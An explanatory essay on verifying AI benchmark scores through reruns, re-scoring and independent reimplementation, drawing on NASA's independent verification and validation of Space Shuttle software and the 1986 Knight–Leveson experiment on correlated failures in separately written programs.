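# Independent Reimplementation as a Check on AI Evaluation Results

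## What an evaluation score depends on, and the ways to check it

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. A program gives the model a set of tasks, collects and grades the answers, and calculates a score, usually a percentage. A benchmark is a set of tasks that many developers share. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model. Governments and customers use these scores to judge whether a model is capable or safe enough for some purpose, but they cannot tell from a score alone whether the program that produced it was faulty.

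One way to check an evaluation score is independent reimplementation, in which other people rewrite the evaluation software from its description, without copying the original code, and compare their results with the published ones. People often do this without planning it as a check. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) compare the life of a benchmark to a game of telephone, in which each new team has to rebuild the test for its own models and code.

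### From one question to a percentage

A hypothetical benchmark has 500 bookkeeping questions, each with a single number as its answer. Question 137 is "A shop buys 60 lamps at $30 each and sells 50 of them at $64 each. What is its profit?" The answer in the key is 1400. The evaluation harness is the code that gives the model each question, runs the model, collects the reply and has it graded.

The harness first puts the question in a prompt, the full text the model receives. The programmer must choose whether the prompt asks for the number alone or for the working as well. A model that needs to write out the intermediate sums may miss question 137 under the first wording and solve it under the second.

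The harness then calls the model, with settings that include a cap on the length of the reply. If the cap is too low, the reply breaks off at "The shop took in $3,200 and spent", and the question is marked wrong even though the model was on its way to the answer. Harnesses commonly work this way. In Inspect, the harness of Britain's AI Security Institute, attempts that hit a limit still receive a score, nearly always "incorrect", according to the documentation page *setting limits*. If the task were to search the shop's ledgers, the model would also need a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and a working loop so that it can act as an agent. The scaffold involves many more choices of this kind.

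Suppose the cap is high and the model replies that the shop took in $3,200, spent $1,800 and so made a profit of $1,400.00, with 10 lamps left over. The harness has to extract an answer from that sentence. It gets 10 if its rule is to take the last number, and 1,400.00 if its rule is to take the last dollar amount.

The grader, the part of the harness that decides whether an output counts as a success, then compares the extracted answer with the answer key. If the two are "1,400.00" and "1400", the model fails when the grader compares them as strings but passes when it converts both to numbers first. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, describes a chain from prompt to generated text, extractor, normalised answer and score, and counts extraction and normalisation as part of the benchmark's definition.

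Some questions never reach the grader because the connection drops or a server times out. Suppose the model answers 360 of the 500 questions correctly and 120 incorrectly, and the other 20 fail this way. The score is 360/500, or 72.0%, if the harness counts the failures as wrong, and 360/480, or 75.0%, if it leaves them out.

Evaluations differ in which failures they count towards the score. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* counts a reply in the wrong format as incorrect, but excludes a sample from the denominator if the verdict from a language model acting as grader is unreadable. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) instead excludes model replies from which it cannot extract an answer. Retries can also affect the score. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that if only certain kinds of question trigger an error, those questions get extra attempts, and so possibly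 a better chance of success than the rest.

The last component is the metric, the rule (and its code) that turns graded outputs into a reported number. Suppose 400 of the 500 questions need one step of arithmetic and 100 need several, and the model solves 300 of the easier questions and 60 of the harder ones. Averaged over questions, with failures counted as wrong, the score is 72.0%. Averaged over the two categories, which score 75% and 60%, it is 67.5%. If the harness runs each question several times, it also needs a rule for combining the attempts. UK AISI's *inspect log* lists Inspect's options, which include the mean and the maximum. A model that solves question 137 on two attempts out of four gets half a point under the mean and a full point under the maximum.

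### Four checks and what each leaves alone

There are four common ways to check a score, and they differ in how much of the original evaluation they replace.

| Check | What stays the same | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Code, settings, questions, answer key | The model's replies |
| Re-score | Questions, answer key, saved replies | The grading, with the old grader or another one |
| Independent reimplementation | The specification, usually with the questions and answer key | The code, and usually the replies |
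| New test items | The kind of task, usually with the harness | Questions and answer key |

A rerun of the original code can show that a published number came from a copying mistake, luck or the particular machine used. It cannot reveal a fault in the code itself. If the harness takes the last number in the reply as the answer, it will record the 10 left-over lamps as the profit every time, on any computer. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) notes that running the same code on the same data makes the same result more likely, but that the result may still be wrong. Raff and Farris (2022), in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, add that a reviewer can run a paper's code and confirm that "it works" without checking that it carries out the method the paper describes.

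A re-score grades the saved outputs again without running the model, so it takes little compute. Inspect has a command for it, and UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains how to apply a different grader to an old log. A new grader that looks for the last dollar amount would expose the fault in question 137, while the old grader would repeat it. A re-score cannot test anything that happened before the model replied. If the length cap cut off a reply, for example, nobody can tell from the log what the model would have written next.

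Independent reimplementation replaces all the code. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, rate it as more rigorous than working with the original code and data, and more likely to reveal flaws, because the second team has to work through the design for itself. It keeps the same specification, the written description of what the program must compute, and usually the same answer key.

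The answer key for question 137 is disputable. It subtracts the cost of all 60 lamps, but an accountant would subtract only the cost of the 50 that the shop sold, which makes the profit $1,700. If two careful teams each write a harness that uses this key, both harnesses will mark the accountant's answer wrong, and their agreement will look like confirmation. This is a common-mode fault, a mistake present in several separately written versions, so comparing them may not reveal it. Such faults can occur even when the specification is correct. For example, two programmers can each forget that numbers may contain commas. The Knight–Leveson experiment of 1986 studied coincident failure, in which separately written programs fail on the same input. Who does the reimplementation also matters. NASA's independent verification and validation, the checking of software by a body separate from its developer,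 distinguishes several kinds of independence.

Running the model on 500 new questions of the same kind tests whether the score holds only for the original 500. If the old harness is reused, its coding errors remain, and the last-number rule will misread new replies as readily as old ones. If the harness is also new, a changed score could come from the questions or from the code. Both problems are good reasons to do as *Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2021) recommends and repeat a study with independently built materials before testing whether its conclusion extends further.

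Researchers disagree about how much the original authors should help a reimplementer. Raff and Farris argue that releasing code can do harm, because it lets authors leave details out of the paper and lets everyone else avoid checking whether the description is sufficient. Biderman and colleagues want authors to publish the exact evaluation code, because papers seldom describe an evaluation fully enough for anyone to rebuild it. The two positions can be combined if a second team writes its version from the description alone and opens the original code only afterwards, to trace the differences. A team that reads the code first may well copy its assumptions.

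The literature uses inconsistent names for these checks. *Artifact Review and Badging*, from ACM, the main professional society for computing, uses "reproducibility" for getting the same result with the authors' own materials and "replicability" for getting it with independently developed ones. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* records that the society used the two words the other way round until 2020. Raff and Farris use "replication" for work with the original code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) uses "robust" for the same data with reimplemented code. "Rerun" and "reimplementation" are harder to misread.

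### Why two implementations disagree

If a second team rebuilds the bookkeeping harness and its score differs from the published 72.0%, the difference can have three kinds of cause, each needing a different fix.

One of the programs may contain a coding error, which means that it violates an identifiable sentence in the specification. For example, the specification may state that losses carry a minus sign, but the new harness drops the sign and accepts a profit of $200 where the answer key has a loss of $200. The fix is to correct the faulty program, which may be either the original or the reimplementation, since new software brings new bugs.

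The specification may instead be ambiguous. For example, it might say "questions the model fails to answer count as wrong" without saying whether a server timeout is the model's failure. One team counts the 20 timeouts as wrong and reports 72.0%; the other leaves them out and reports 75.0%. Both followed the specification, so correcting either program would be arbitrary, and the specification itself needs fixing. Some fields settle such cases with a reference implementation, a program whose output everyone accepts as correct by definition. This resolves the disagreement, but any bug in the reference program becomes part of the definition. Biderman and colleagues point out that many language-model benchmarks have no reference implementation for the way people now use them, because their designers built them for an earlier generation of models.

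The remaining possibility is that the teams legitimately used different settings. The specification lets users choose the cap on reply length. One team allowed 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), the other allowed 4,000, and both reported their caps. Neither made a mistake, but the two percentages measure the model under different conditions, so each should be reported with its cap. If one team had not disclosed its cap, readers could not have distinguished this case from an error.

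When two harnesses produce different scores, the teams can start by comparing settings. If the gap closes once both harnesses use the same cap and the same prompt, the settings explain it. If it doesn't, each team can grade the other's saved replies and list the questions on which the graders differ. The list is useful even when the totals agree, because ten questions wrongly passed and ten wrongly failed cancel out in the percentage.

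### How large a gap needs an explanation

Two scores can also differ by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. For a pass rate p on n independent questions, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate over the whole pool, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

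With p = 0.72 and n = 500, the standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28/500) = 0.020, or 2.0 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so the interval around 72.0% runs from about 68.1% to 75.9%. For two such scores on separate draws of 500 questions, the standard error of the gap is √(2.0² + 2.0²) = 2.8 points, and chance alone will produce a gap of no more than about 5.6 points in 19 cases out of 20.

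However, two implementations of one benchmark normally share their questions, and in that case a margin of 5.6 points is too lenient. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from variation in a model's answers to the same question. Rerunning the same questions shows only prediction noise. The US standards agency NIST similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST notes that the two may differ and need different calculations.

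Suppose that, of the toy benchmark's 500 questions, the model always solves 300, never solves 80, and solves each of the other 120 half the time. On average it gets 300 + 60 = 360 right, or 72.0%. Only the results on the 120 uncertain questions vary between runs. Each of these questions contributes a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the number of correct answers has a variance of 30, and the gap between two independent runs has a variance of 60. The standard deviation of the gap is the square root of 60, about 7.7 questions. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 15 questions, or 3.0 points. A gap of 4 points between two harnesses on the same 500 questions would therefore need explaining, although it would be unremarkable on two separate sets.

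Nobody knows in advance which questions are uncertain, but running one harness twice gives an estimate of how many there are. Two runs will disagree on about half of the 120 uncertain questions, and that number, 60, is also the variance of the gap between their scores. Doubling the square root of the number of disagreements therefore gives a rough limit, in questions, on the gap that chance is likely to produce. Averaging several runs lowers the limit: with four runs on each side, it falls from 3.0 points to 1.5. Setting the model's temperature to zero also makes its replies less random, but Miller advises against it because it alters the model's behaviour and can shift the score itself.

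All of this assumes that the questions are independent. If the 500 questions covered 100 shops, with five questions about each, and a model that understood a shop's accounts got all five right, the test would in effect have only 100 observations, and the standard error of the pass rate would be 4.5 points instead of 2.0. Miller gives a correction for such clusters.

In a re-score, two graders score the same saved replies, so their results should match exactly, provided that the graders are ordinary code and not language models, whose grading can vary by chance. Any difference, even on one question, has a cause that someone can find. On a 500-question test, a coding error that marks five correct replies wrong lowers the score by one percentage point. Two fresh runs can easily differ by that much by chance, so comparing their percentages would not reveal the error. Grading one set of saved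 replies with both programs would reveal all five mistakes.

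## NASA's independent verification and validation

A mistake in spacecraft software, like one in an evaluation harness, can go unnoticed through years of use. NASA guards against such mistakes with an outside check called independent verification and validation (IV&V). Verification checks whether a program matches its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. Validation can therefore expose a fault in the specification itself, which a reimplementation would probably reproduce.

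### How NASA came to require it

The Space Shuttle depended on software for launch, orbital flight, entry and landing. IBM wrote the primary flight software, about 500,000 lines of code. IBM also did most of what NASA called its independent checking, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993).

That arrangement ended after the loss of the shuttle Challenger and its crew in 1986. A failed booster rocket seal caused the accident, but later inquiries also examined software. In January 1988 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and engineering, objected that largely the same organisations built and checked the Shuttle's hardware and software. A House committee called for IV&V in March, and in May NASA hired the software company Intermetrics to do it.

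Within four years the Shuttle program office planned to cancel the contract. It considered the software and the developers' own checks mature, and thought the $3.2 million a year might be better spent elsewhere. NASA asked the council for advice, and in July 1992 a new committee under Nancy Leveson, of the Knight–Leveson experiment, recommended keeping IV&V. NASA then made it a permanent part of the program. In 1993 the agency opened a dedicated facility in West Virginia, which NASA's *About IV&V* credits to the council and the presidential commission on Challenger.

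### Technical, managerial and financial independence

NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) defines three kinds of independence. The Shuttle programme's history has an example of each being weak or missing.

Technical independence means that the people checking a system take no part in developing it and form their own understanding of the problem. The National Research Council adds that they should have their own test tools, or at least test any shared tools separately, because a faulty tool can hide the same error from both teams. The developers of the Shuttle's backup flight software saved money by reusing test data from the primary software, which reduced their independence. In one test case the two programs agreed closely but were both wrong. Chevers writes in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes*, a NASA account of the project,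 that the error would not have had a major effect on the flight. The backup developers did more of their own analysis afterwards.

Managerial independence means that the checkers belong to a different organisation from the developers and project managers. They decide what to examine, how and when, and they can report a finding without the developers' approval. Intermetrics had little of this freedom, because the board that approved changes to the Shuttle's software also controlled which functions Intermetrics could investigate.

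Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget. Intermetrics got its money from the Shuttle program office, which wanted to end the contract. Before proposing to cancel IV&V, the office had cut the team from 40 people to 24. The number of functions the team was to check fell from 15 to 6, and those dropped included the software that managed the Shuttle's redundant equipment.

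The National Research Council concluded that Intermetrics had good technical independence but little of the other two kinds. Even its technical independence was limited, because Intermetrics had supplied the compiler for both flight programs and had written part of the backup software in the 1970s. The definition of technical independence applies to the people doing the checking, so a company can meet it by assigning different staff, but those staff still inherit some of their employer's assumptions.

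The council distinguished four common arrangements:

| Form of IV&V | Who does the checking | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | A team reporting to a part of the customer's organisation that does not run the development | Technical, managerial and financial |
| Modified | A separate company, under the same overall manager as the developers | Partly technical and managerial |
| Internal | A team in the developer's company, under different managers | Some technical and managerial |
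| Embedded | A team working beside the developers, under the same managers | None of the three, strictly speaking |

The US Navy used the classical form for its Trident submarines, with one naval laboratory writing the software and another checking it. But US Air Force representatives told the committee that the further a team was from daily development, the longer its findings took to reach the developers. The Shuttle program combined the modified form, carried out by Intermetrics, with internal checking by each developer. The committee accepted this as a compromise between independence and teamwork but wanted IV&V moved out of the program's control. GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, had also called for independent oversight.

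### Which software gets checked

The general rules come from standard 1012 of IEEE (2024), the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers. They base the required checks on the software's integrity level, which reflects how much depends on the software working properly. An earlier edition, IEEE's *System, Software, and Hardware Verification and Validation* (2016), sets minimum tasks for each of four levels. Higher levels require more checking, but not necessarily independent checking. The National Research Council found that customers typically paid for full independence when an error could cause deaths, the loss of a mission or a large financial loss.

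In the first of two steps, NASA decides which projects need IV&V. NPR 7150.2, its software engineering requirements document, requires IV&V for Category 1 projects, which include crewed spaceflight, and for Category 2 projects whose payloads fall into the two most critical risk classes. NASA's head of safety and mission assurance can add others. As of 2014, the office of NASA's chief engineer selected projects each year by the likelihood and potential consequences of software problems, according to SpaceRef's *NASA OIG*.

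The IV&V team then decides which parts of a selected project to examine. NASA's standard acknowledges that the team cannot check everything, so the team ranks the software's functions by the harm a failure could do and the chance of a hidden defect. It revises the ranking as it learns more. It also has to negotiate its plan with the project, which is in tension with the rule that it decides for itself what to analyse.

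Either step can leave out software that matters. SpaceRef's *NASA OIG* (2003) summarises an audit by NASA's Inspector General, which found that NASA had not ensured that every eligible project was considered for IV&V. In May 1992, the crew of the shuttle Endeavour almost had to abandon a satellite rescue because a rendezvous routine failed to reach a solution. The routine compared high-precision position and velocity values with limits stored at lower precision. NASA did not class the routine as critical, and Intermetrics was concentrating on ascent and descent. The committee blamed erroneous requirements and recommended that IV&V cover some non-critical functions as well.

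### What the checkers do

Most IV&V consists of analysing and testing what the developers have produced. NASA's standard has 49 numbered requirements for an IV&V team, and writing the program again is not among them. The team reads the requirements, design, code and test plans. It traces each piece of code back to a requirement to check that nothing is missing or extra, and runs analysis tools on the source code. It also checks whether the developers' tests have objective pass criteria for both normal and abnormal conditions. The team must run its own tests for every software requirement connected with a hazard.

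This kind of reading can find a fault before it produces a wrong result. When the Shuttle received new computers, programmers changed the software from 16-bit to 20-bit memory addresses and mistakenly used some bits reserved for the processor. Running the affected instructions would have sent the program to unknown locations in memory. Intermetrics filed five reports on the problem. NASA gave them low severity ratings because the fix required changes only to the documentation and compiler, but the committee thought the consequences could have been worse if nobody had raised the issue.

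For an AI evaluation, the equivalent would be an outside team that reads the harness, the prompts and the grader's tests. This review can cover questions that a rerun, a re-score or a reimplementation does not, such as whether the answer key is right.

### The Shuttle's second flight program

NASA wrote a second program for the Shuttle's flight control. The vehicle had five identical computers, and four of them ran the same primary software during critical phases. If one of those four failed, the other three could outvote it. But a programming error would affect all four at once, and a crew could then lose control of the vehicle during ascent or re-entry.

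An expert panel called this an unnecessary risk while NASA was preparing the Shuttle's first glide tests in the 1970s. Apollo spacecraft had manual modes that bypassed the computer, but the Shuttle had no direct manual control. More testing could not remove the danger either. Humphrey and Price estimate in *Flight Software Fault Tolerance via the Backup Flight System* that trying every combination of branches in the primary software would have taken more than 10,000 years of computer time.

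NASA considered having isolated programmers write a complete second version, but rejected the idea because it was too expensive and a backup did not need many of the primary's functions. Instead, it commissioned a smaller program to run on the fifth computer. IBM had written the primary software in Houston, so NASA gave the backup to Rockwell in California. Intermetrics and the Draper Laboratory wrote parts of it for the orbital flights. The backup occupied about 100,000 words of computer memory, compared with more than 400,000 for the primary. It covered only ascent and descent. The astronauts had to switch to it by hand, and it was then meant to bring them to a safe orbit or a landing.

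The two programs had different operating systems, but according to Garman (1981), in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*, they shared the same requirements, programming language, compiler and type of computer. The backup therefore protected well against an error in IBM's code, but much less against an error in the requirements.

On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the planned first launch, astronauts and technicians tried to start the backup but could not get it to synchronise with the primary. Garman, then deputy chief of NASA's spacecraft software division, explains why.

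To be ready to take over, the backup had to follow the flight by reading sensor data as the primary computers fetched them. Each fetch had a fixed time slot. If a fetch came outside its slot, the backup stopped reading that group of data lines, in case the primary had failed and the data were corrupt.

The first primary computer switched on set the timetable for almost all repeated tasks, so it needed the current time. Normally the primary computers took the time from the first entry in a queue of scheduled tasks. That entry was always close to the present, and using it gave all four computers exactly the same value. At first start-up the queue should have been empty, so the computer would have read its clock. But about two years before the flight, programmers had added a subroutine that placed an entry in the queue just before this calculation. About a year later they lengthened a delay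 in the subroutine, which moved the entry further into the future.

From then on, the first computer had a 1 in 67 chance of treating its chosen start time as already past, in which case the operating system would postpone the start by one cycle. This happened when technicians switched on the first computer 30 hours before the scheduled launch, so almost all the primary's tasks ran one cycle late. A few tasks, including the one that fetched commands from the ground, did not use the calculated start time and ran on schedule. These fetches appeared one cycle early to the backup, so it stopped reading two of the four groups of data lines that carried most of the flight-control information.

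Engineers at first suspected the backup, because the primary had been running smoothly for almost 30 hours. They found the timing fault in the primary only after IBM examined the memory of the primary's computers. Restarting the computers that night cleared the fault, and the Shuttle lifted off on Sunday 12 April. An IBM analyst worked out the full explanation about eight hours after launch.

The second program exposed an error in the first that had gone undetected through thousands of hours of testing. A laboratory had apparently met the same fault four months earlier without recognising it. The error was minor, and Chevers writes that the mission could have flown successfully with it. It stopped the launch only because the two programs had to work in step. Garman reports that engineers still disagreed about whether the backup had made the system more reliable. Two evaluation harnesses can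 run separately, so a reimplementation avoids this synchronisation problem. Suspecting the wrong program is harder to avoid. When two results differ, people will tend to blame the newer program, but in NASA's case the fault was in the older one.

NASA had expected to remove the backup after the test flights, but kept it because new errors continued to turn up in the primary software.

### What IV&V finds and what it costs

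The best-documented figures come from the 1992 review, which NASA paid for. The committee studied records and heard from the program office, the developers, the IV&V contractors and outside experts. Since 1988 the contractors had written or prompted 37 error reports. Twelve concerned Severity 1 errors, which could destroy the Shuttle or kill its crew, however unlikely that was. Three more concerned errors that could be fatal, but only in situations that flight rules or the Shuttle's physical limits already excluded. Four of the twelve Severity 1 errors lay in the interaction between the primary and backup software, for which no single developer had full responsibility. One of those four could have shut down all the main engines.

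At $3.2 million a year, four years of IV&V cost about $13 million, or roughly $1 million for each Severity 1 error. The actual cost was probably higher because the team was larger at first. NASA estimated that a replacement orbiter would cost about $2 billion. At that price, and not counting the crew's lives, IV&V would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of losing an orbiter by 0.16 percentage points a year. The committee held that no one could accurately assess the risk of a software accident, so nobody could say whether IV&V achieved this.

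The error count is also hard to interpret. The developers' checks had missed these errors, but later tests might have found some of them before a flight. The count also omits errors that developers avoided after talking to the IV&V team. IBM, Rockwell and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected that the evidence did not justify calling the software process inadequate without IV&V, at least for their own parts of it. The committee replied that it had judged the process as a whole.

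Other researchers have tried to estimate the value of IV&V, often with NASA funding, and some had a stake in the answer. *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness*, by Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues (1997), examined IV&V of one Shuttle system, which updated flight data on launch day. NASA funded the work, and McCaugherty worked for Intermetrics. Zelkowitz and Rus studied the IV&V facility's role in maintaining the Shuttle's software in *The Role of Independent Verification and Validation*, which the facility paid for. Raffo, Nayak and colleagues used a NASA grant to simulate software development in *Using Software Process Simulation to Assess the Impact of IV&V Activities*. Their estimates depend on the model's assumptions.

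Calculations of return on investment rest on a similar assumption. NASA's *ROI Example* starts from the fact that a bug costs more to deal with in orbit than during development, so the saving depends on how many bugs would have stayed hidden until the spacecraft was in orbit, which nobody observes. In 2006 the IV&V facility reported a benefit of $1.6 billion for one year. *Rocket science and big money*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that this was close to a tenth of NASA's budget and cites the figure as an example of a claim that readers should not accept on reputation.

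A more basic objection is that researchers have rarely compared projects that had IV&V with similar ones that did not. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), a study funded by NASA's Langley Research Center, reports an experiment in which only one of two development groups was given an IV&V team. This is the right kind of comparison, but with one group on each side, any difference could come from the programmers. Page's *Methodology Evaluation*, a study for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, examined the effects of IV&V on only one class of application.

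The 1992 committee gave more weight to the potentially catastrophic errors that IV&V had found than to any trend in error counts, because a single error can cause a disaster. Accidents caused by software are also so rare that comparing accident rates with and without IV&V would take far more missions than NASA flies. This is a good argument for checking the Shuttle's software further, but it does not establish that the check had to be independent. The developers might have found the same errors with another $3.2 million a year for their own testing.

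## The Knight–Leveson experiment of 1986

NASA gave the Shuttle only a partial second program because a complete one would have cost too much. Other engineers wanted several complete programs. In N-version programming, which Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) helped develop in the 1970s, several teams separately write the same program from one specification. All the versions then run on the same inputs, and a voting program selects the majority output.

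By the mid-1980s a few safety-critical systems used a two-version form of the idea. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish State Railways turned signals red in the Gothenburg area when two programs disagreed. Some researchers also proposed testing a program by running it and a second version on many inputs and accepting any output on which the two agreed, so that testers wouldn't have to work out the right answer for every test. Checking a metric by independent reimplementation relies on the same reasoning.

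These uses all assume that separately written programs seldom fail on the same input. Many reliability calculations went further and assumed that the failures are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one version has failed on an input does not change the chance that another fails on it. Two versions that each fail on one input in a thousand would then fail together on one in a million. John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, designed an experiment to test whether failures are independent.

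### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine, each write the same program in Pascal. All were graduate students or advanced undergraduates. Most had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees, but two had more than five years.

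The program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. It received up to 100 points representing radar echoes and checked 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then combined the results using rules supplied with the input. Each run produced 241 true-or-false values: a 15 by 15 table, a list of 15 and the launch decision.

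The problem came from an aerospace company, and another research institute had already used it in a smaller experiment. That experiment exposed ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson could correct them before their students started. They also gave every student the same function for comparing decimal numbers, because harmless rounding differences had looked like failures in the earlier experiment.

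The students knew the purpose of the experiment and were told not to discuss the work with each other. They emailed questions about the specification, and if a question revealed a general flaw in it, everyone received the answer. Each student had 15 sample inputs with correct outputs for debugging. A finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. The researchers generated a different set for each program, because a common test would have removed the same faults from all of them.

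Between May and September 1984 the researchers ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs. They compared the outputs with those of a 28th, "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 values differed from the gold program's, or if it crashed. A mistake common to all 28 programs would have gone unnoticed, but as Knight and Leveson point out, such a mistake would only have strengthened their conclusion.

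The students' programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. The researchers regarded each input as an unusual event for a radar system. If such an event occurred every ten minutes, a million of them would take about twenty years.

### The test of independence

Let p₁, p₂, …, p₂₇ be the failure rates of the versions. If they fail independently, the probability that none of them fails on a given input is

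P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

For the case in which only version 1 fails, the factor (1 − p₁) becomes p₁, so the probability is P₀ × p₁/(1 − p₁). Adding the corresponding terms for all the versions gives the probability that exactly one fails:

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)].

The probability that two or more fail is whatever remains:

P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁.

If the versions failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson measured, P₀ would be 0.981165 and P₁ would be 0.018708, leaving a probability of 0.000127 that two or more versions fail on the same input. Two or more should then have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs, with a standard deviation of about 11, but they did so on 1,255. Knight and Leveson report that this is 100.51 standard deviations above the expected number (the failure counts they print give 100.2). A value of 2.33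 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

The excess is more striking for groups of three or more versions. If the versions failed independently, three or more would fail together on about one in two million inputs. In the experiment, three or more failed together on 704 of one million inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs.

Knight and Leveson's counts suggest that using versions from different universities, where students had different teachers and so might make different mistakes, reduced joint failures only slightly. Pairs of versions from different universities failed together about 30 times as often as independence predicts, and pairs from the same university about 40 times as often. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved versions from both universities.

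### The mistakes the programmers shared

The researchers traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. The faults confined to one program were often slips. One programmer forgot to set a function's result on one path through the code, so the function returned whatever was in memory, and that version failed 607 times as a result. In another case the programmer typed `y[i]` where the code needed `y[j]`, which caused 1,297 failures.

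The shared faults were subtler. The specification required programs to compare angles, but four programmers compared their cosines instead. This works in exact arithmetic, because different angles between 0° and 180° have different cosines. But the cosine changes very slowly near 0° and 180°. The cosines of 0° and 1° differ by only about 0.00015, so a comparison with limited precision can treat two different angles as equal. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight inputs.

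Another shared fault concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can test this by taking one point as the vertex and measuring the angle to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 0° or, when the vertex lies between the others, 180°. More than one programmer forgot the 180° case. One version failed 231 times as a result and another only 37 times, because the rest of their code was different. The first version failed every time the second did.

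Some programmers had not understood the limits of computer arithmetic, and others had overlooked a case in the geometry. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either fault. Debugging may also have raised the proportion of shared faults, since compilers and tests catch slips more easily than misconceptions.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined the faults further in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. They found that apparently different logical errors tended to cause failures on the same inputs, so two programs could fail together without containing the same mistake. Some inputs were evidently difficult for several parts of the program at once. They also concluded that minor changes in how the programmers worked would have done little to prevent correlated failures.

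### How much a second version would have caught

Independence matters a great deal to an engineer who wants to multiply failure rates to claim one failure in a billion. Someone checking a metric needs to know how often a second program would fail on the same input as the first. Knight and Leveson did not calculate this, but the counts they published are enough to derive it. An input on which three versions fail contains three pairs of failing versions, one on which four fail contains six, and so on.

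| Versions failing together | Inputs | Pairs per input | Pairs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | 1 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 | 3 | 1,029 |
| 4 | 242 | 6 | 1,452 |
| 5 | 73 | 10 | 730 |
| 6 | 32 | 15 | 480 |
| 7 | 12 | 21 | 252 |
| 8 | 2 | 28 | 56 |
| All | 1,255 | | 4,550 |

The 27 versions form 351 pairs, and the average pair failed together on 4,550/351, or about 13, of the million inputs. The versions had 18,962 failures in total, an average of 702 each. When one version failed, a second version chosen at random also failed in about 13 cases out of 702, or 1.8%. This is about 36 times the rate under independence, but comparing the two programs' outputs would still have exposed about 98% of the failures. The true share exposed may be slightly higher, because Knight and Leveson counted two versions as failing together even if they gave different wrong outputs, which a comparison would have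 exposed.

This average is influenced by one bad program, version 22, which supplied 9,656 of the failures, just over half. Among the other 26 versions, the chance that a second version failed where the first had failed was at most 3.8%, so a comparison would still have exposed at least 96% of the first version's failures.

The average also hides some pairs for which the check would have been nearly useless. Version 20 failed on all 323 inputs on which version 8 failed, and on another 613 as well. If the two versions gave the same wrong output on every shared failure, comparing them would have produced 613 disagreements, all caused by errors in version 20. An investigator who traced each disagreement to its cause would have fixed version 20 and gained unjustified confidence in version 8. Among the 90 pairs of a Virginia version and a California version that each failed at least once, there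 were four in which one version failed on every input that the other failed on.

A comparison also reveals a fault only if some input triggers it. The median version failed on 97 inputs in a million. On 500 random inputs, the size of the hypothetical bookkeeping benchmark, such a version would have had about a 5% chance of failing at all. Two programs can therefore agree on a whole benchmark while one contains a serious error. The published score would be right, but the error could affect the score of a later model whose answers look different. Someone comparing two implementations of a metric should add awkward inputs, such as empty answers, ties and numbers with commas.

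### Why separately written programs fail together

Shortly before the experiment was published, two NASA researchers gave a mathematical reason to expect its result. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) consider the population of programs that programmers might write to a given specification. They define θ(x) as the proportion of these programs that fail on input x, so a high θ(x) means that many programmers would get that input wrong.

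Suppose many programmers write graders for the bookkeeping benchmark. Half of the model's answers are plain numbers, which 10% of the graders misread, and the other half are numbers with commas, which 50% misread. A grader chosen at random misreads 30% of the answers on average. If two such graders failed independently, both would misread 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the answers. But both misread a plain number with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% and a number with commas with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, so on average both misread 13% of the answers.

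Nobody in this example copied anyone else's work, and on any particular answer the two graders do fail independently. The dependence arises because the answers vary in difficulty. If the first grader fails, the answer probably contains a comma, and that raises the chance that the second grader fails from 30% to 43%. In general, for two programs chosen at random,

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

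where E is the average over the inputs and Var is the variance. In the example the average is 0.3, and each kind of answer is 0.2 away from it, so the variance is 0.04 and the result is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. The variance can never be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Keeping the programmers apart is therefore not enough to make their programs fail independently.

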